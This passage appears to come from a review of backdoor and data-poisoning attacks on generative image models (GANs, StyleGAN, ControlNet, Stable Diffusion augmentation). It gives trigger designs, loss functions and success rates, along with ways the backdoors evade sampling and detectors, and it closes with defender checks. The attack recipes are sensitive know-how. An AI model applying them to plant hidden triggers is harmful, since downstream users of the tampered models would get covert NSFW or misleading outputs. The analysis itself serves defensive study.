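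Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020), in *BAAAN*, had already found a way to make the connection, with a second discriminator. Their trigger sets the last entry of the latent vector to −100, a value that a normal distribution effectively never produces. One discriminator compares G's ordinary output with the original data, and the other, $D_{bd}$, compares its triggered output with the target data. G then maximises

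$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[\log D(G(z))]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[\log D_{bd}(G(z_{bd}))]$$

where $z_{bd}$ is a latent vector with the trigger. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the Fréchet inception distance of the ordinary images stayed within about 2% of a clean GAN's. The targets were easy, though, because they were subsets of the original data, such as the digits 0 to 4. The generator had to learn to draw those anyway.

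### Writing the backdoor into the objective

Rawat and colleagues put both aims directly into the loss of the backdoored generator G*:

$$L = L_{\text{stealth}}+\lambda\,\|G^*(z_{\text{trigger}})-x_{\text{target}}\|_2^2$$

The second term specifies the latent vector and the image it must produce, so the attacker does not depend on the GAN to pick up the target from its data. For an attacker who trains the generator from scratch, the stealth term is the usual GAN loss. For one who starts from a finished generator G, it is

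$$L_{\text{stealth}}=\mathbb{E}_z\|G^*(z)-G(z)\|_2^2$$

Suppose images have two pixels. For an ordinary latent vector, G produces (0.2, 0.4) and G* produces (0.2, 0.5), so the stealth term is 0.01. For the trigger, G* produces (0.9, 0.2) and the target is (1, 0), so the squared distance is 0.05. With λ = 1, the loss is 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06. Training lowers it by moving G*'s ordinary output toward G's and its trigger output toward the target. This version needs neither the original training data nor a discriminator.

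An attacker with a trained generator can retrain its weights, or freeze them and add new units that learn the backdoor. The table compares these methods with BAAAN. Each cell lists the MNIST result first, then the CIFAR-10 result. The last three columns show squared distances from the devil's face.

| Generator | Fréchet inception distance | Output for the trigger | Closest of a million samples | Best match found by a search |
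|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 7.7 / 51.4 | – | 1,820 / 1,078 | 821 / 263 |
| BAAAN | 9.7 / 54.3 | 0.14 / 1.0 | 1,824 / 337 | 0.08 / 0.22 |
| Trained from scratch | 7.9 / 53.6 | 0.16 / 2.3 | 882 / 857 | 0.10 / 0.51 |
| Retrained | 7.0 / 51.5 | 0.008 / 0.003 | 1,814 / 1,069 | 0.002 / 0.002 |
| Expanded with new units | 7.0 / 51.6 | 0.41 / 0.003 | 1,814 / 1,078 | 816 / 363 |

All four attacks reproduced the devil's face almost exactly, and the ordinary images were nearly as good as before.

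The attack also works on StyleGAN. Hiding a stop sign in it took less than a day on one graphics card and added 4.7 million parameters, an increase of about 18%. The pixel values of ordinary faces changed by just over 2% on average, though the stop sign had visible flaws. In another test, the attacker hid a whole second set of images in a digit generator, which then produced pictures of clothes whenever the first half of the latent vector was zero.

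### What a million samples missed

The simplest check, generating many images and looking for odd ones, mostly failed. In five of the eight tests with a backdoor, the closest of a million samples was about as far from the devil's face as the closest sample from a clean generator. In the other three, the backdoored generator's closest sample was nearer, but the researchers could tell only because they knew which image to compare it with.

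Rawat and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, sampling has some chance of detecting the poisoning. A continuous network cannot jump from a digit to a devil's face, so if the trigger lies where ordinary latent vectors can fall, some latent vectors around it must produce images that are neither. But the chance of drawing one can be extremely small. In their example, the odd images appear only when all 128 entries of the latent vector are positive. Each entry is positive half the time, so the probability is 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. A million draws raise it to only 3 × 10⁻³³.

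If a million randomly generated images are all normal, this shows only (with 95% confidence) that fewer than about three in a million of the generator's outputs are abnormal. This limit does not protect against an attacker who chooses the latent vector.

Using GAN inversion to search for the suspected target, here the devil's face, works better. This exposed every backdoor in the table except those in the expanded generators. On CIFAR-10, the search of the expanded generator stopped at a distance of 363 from the target, even though the trigger produced an image at a distance of 0.003. The same search got closer on the unpoisoned generator, so a failed search is poor evidence that a generator is clean. Rawat and colleagues suspect that gradients vanish in the added part. They found a more effective search, but it required knowing which weights the attacker had added.

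All of these searches also began with the target image already known. A real user could try a few likely targets, such as stop signs or banned symbols, but not every image an attacker might choose.

Inspecting the weights can reveal a backdoor that the search misses. In the small expanded generators, the weight matrices contain blocks of zeros where the old and new units do not connect. The altered StyleGAN has no such pattern. Rawat and colleagues think a search is probably the only way to find its backdoor, but they give no result for one.

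A cruder attack adds a second generator and a switch that activates it when the trigger arrives. Without the trigger, the output is identical to the clean generator's, so ordinary sampling doesn't reveal the attack. Anyone who can inspect the network's architecture will see the extra branch, but someone who uses the generator only through a web service cannot rule it out.

### When the condition is the trigger

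Poisoning the training data can be enough to backdoor a conditional generator, because that data contains both inputs and outputs. The attacker can add the trigger to an input and pair it with the desired output.

Ding, Tian and colleagues, in *Poisoning Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving*, poisoned networks that remove rain from a car's camera images. Such a network trains on pairs of rainy and clear pictures. The attacker pastes a red traffic light into a rainy picture and a green one at the same place in the clear picture, and the network learns to change the light while it removes the rain. To make the change depend on a trigger, the attacker includes the trigger in half of the altered pairs. The other half have no trigger and show a red light in both pictures, so the network learns to change the light only when the trigger is present.

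Diffusion models have the same weakness. Lapid and Dubin (2025), in *Losing Control*, attacked ControlNet, an add-on network that lets a user steer the diffusion model Stable Diffusion with an image, such as a photograph's edge outline. They put a logo in the corner of some training photographs, extracted the edges and paired each outline with a fixed NSFW ("not safe for work") image. They did not change the training procedure.

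Here, attack success rate instead means the share of triggered outputs that an NSFW detector flags and that also resemble the attacker's image. The columns show what share of the ControlNet's training data was poisoned.

| Data and Stable Diffusion version | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, v1.5 | 91% | 100% | 89% |
| ImageNet, v2 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| CelebA-HQ, v1.5 | 64% | 96% | 96% |
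| CelebA-HQ, v2 | 98% | 74% | 92% |

They sampled 1,000 training images per dataset, so 1% is about ten poisoned pairs. Their conclusion that this gives a success rate above 90% holds for two of the four rows. More poison did not always raise the success rate, and the drop from 98% to 74% in the last row is too large to be explained by the test set of 100 images. It may reflect differences between training runs, but the results include no measure of that variation.

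The evidence for stealth is weaker. Lapid and Dubin write that without the trigger, a poisoned ControlNet's outputs look the same as those of an unpoisoned one, but their table of image quality doesn't include an unpoisoned ControlNet. They also didn't test any defences.

The logo trigger is easier to use than a secret latent vector because the attacker only has to submit a picture. The logo covers a tenth of the image area and is conspicuous at full strength. At low strength, it was almost invisible in the photograph but still showed up in the extracted edges.

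The paper also lists earlier attacks on diffusion models that do not use ControlNet. One of them, Nightshade, makes faint changes to correctly labelled images so that a model trained on them produces the wrong subject for a given prompt.

### Poison in generated training data

Someone who uses a GAN to make extra training images draws ordinary latent vectors, so a backdoor like the devil's face would almost never appear in those images. An attacker who wants to poison a classifier trained on them has to alter the generator's normal output.

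*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies this with Stable Diffusion. The owner of a small dataset adds four generated images for each original. The attacker hides a trigger in some of the generated images of the target class and leaves their labels correct, as in other clean-label backdoors. The attacker poisons 20% of the target class, counting originals and generated images together, so a class with 100 originals has 100 poisoned images out of 500.

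Triggers added to the pixels were less effective on generated images. COMBAT, which trains a network to make faint triggers, had an average attack success rate of 22.7% across six datasets when it poisoned original images and 7.9% when it poisoned generated ones. Narcissus's rate fell from 25.3% to 18.4%. Both attacks were weak even on original images, partly because the tests required invisible triggers.

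Xiang and colleagues say the loss occurs because the classifier can recognise the image without the trigger, which is much the same explanation Turner and colleagues gave for the failure of the plain trigger. They therefore measured how confident a clean classifier remained in the target class after the trigger was added. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, its average confidence was 0.33 for original images and 0.45 for generated ones, which fits the explanation. On a dataset of pets, however, confidence was nearly the same for both (0.29 and 0.30), but COMBAT's success rate still fell from 18.1% to 4.4%, so something else must account for most of that drop.

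Their own attack, InvLBA, changes the compressed version of the image in which Stable Diffusion works. If z is this compressed version, the poisoned one is

$$z'=(1+w)\,z+b$$

with the same w and b for every poisoned image and a limit on the total change. The attacker trains w and b so that a fixed classifier assigns the resulting images to the target class. Stable Diffusion then finishes the picture from z′, so the trigger becomes part of the picture's own detail instead of a pattern laid over it.

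InvLBA's average success rate was 71.7%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The rate ranged from 39.9% on a dataset with 196 types of car to 98.3% on a small subset of CIFAR-10. The 46-point improvement reported in the abstract is over Narcissus on original images. The improvement over Narcissus on generated images is 53 points.

Some of this success may come from the trigger acting as an ordinary adversarial perturbation rather than from the poison, because the attacker trains it to push images towards the target class in a classifier that has no backdoor. Applying the trigger to a classifier trained without poison would show how much of the 71.7% remains, but the main results don't include this control. Training the trigger this way also seems inconsistent with the explanation above, because it raises a classifier's confidence in the target class, while the explanation requires lower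 confidence.

The evidence that people cannot see the trigger is better than in most of this literature. Twenty participants, briefed on what triggers look like, tried to pick the one poisoned image out of five. They chose wrongly 80.2% of the time, about the 80% expected from guessing. Neural Cleanse also failed to flag the backdoored classifiers. The diffusion-based cleaner DATAELIXIR lowered the attack's success rate by 16 to 21 percentage points on three datasets but left it above 50% on each.

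In *VagueGAN*, Faisal and Jhuma (2025) claim that poison in a GAN can also pass into Stable Diffusion, but their evidence is weak. Their GAN takes an image as input, and a third network adds faint perturbations to that image during training. To test for a backdoor, they put a small square in the corner of the input and measured how much the same corner of the output changed. The change was 0.0236 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 3 of 255 brightness levels. An unpoisoned generator might well respond the same way, but they did not test one. The square also does not appear in the training they describe.

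They also report that a standard detector found only 10.5% of the poisoned images, and that 30% of the images it flagged were poisoned. But 30% of the training inputs were poisoned and the detector flagged about a tenth of all inputs, so flagging a tenth at random would have given almost the same figures. This could mean that the poison was well hidden or that it did very little.

These figures come from a GAN trained on a single image. The paper also mentions CelebA and CIFAR-10 when describing its experiments, but gives no separate results for them. For the transfer to Stable Diffusion, Faisal and Jhuma offer only example pictures. They used different edge detection methods for the clean and poisoned examples, so the visible differences may not be due to the poison at all.

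### What a user can check

Anyone who downloads a generator should inspect its layout and weights as well as its images. Extra branches, blocks of zeros, unusually large bias values and units that stay inactive on ordinary latent vectors are possible signs of tampering. A model much larger than others for the same task can also be a sign, although Rawat and colleagues note that normal sizes vary by a factor of ten.

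Users should also generate their own random numbers and not rely on a seed in the supplier's sample code. It is suspicious if a supplier prescribes an unusual distribution for the latent vectors, because a trigger could lie in a gap in that distribution, where sampling would miss it. With a conditional generator, users would also have to vary the condition images, since the trigger may be in one of them.

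A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Rawat and colleagues trained new generators to copy the backdoored MNIST ones using only ordinary latent vectors, not the trigger. The copies' output for the trigger was at a squared distance of at least 980 from the devil's face, while ordinary outputs changed by only 12 to 24. Switching off half of the activations in one layer also spoiled the face in three of the four generators, but left BAAAN's largely intact. Copying a model as large as StyleGAN may cost too much for someone who downloaded it to avoid the expense of training.

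None of this helps if the supplier sends finished images instead of a generator. The buyer can then examine only the data, and with InvLBA the labels are correct and the trigger is invisible. A buyer who still has the original photographs can at least train a second classifier on those alone and look for images on which the two classifiers disagree. With 100 photographs per class, though, many of the disagreements will be ordinary mistakes.
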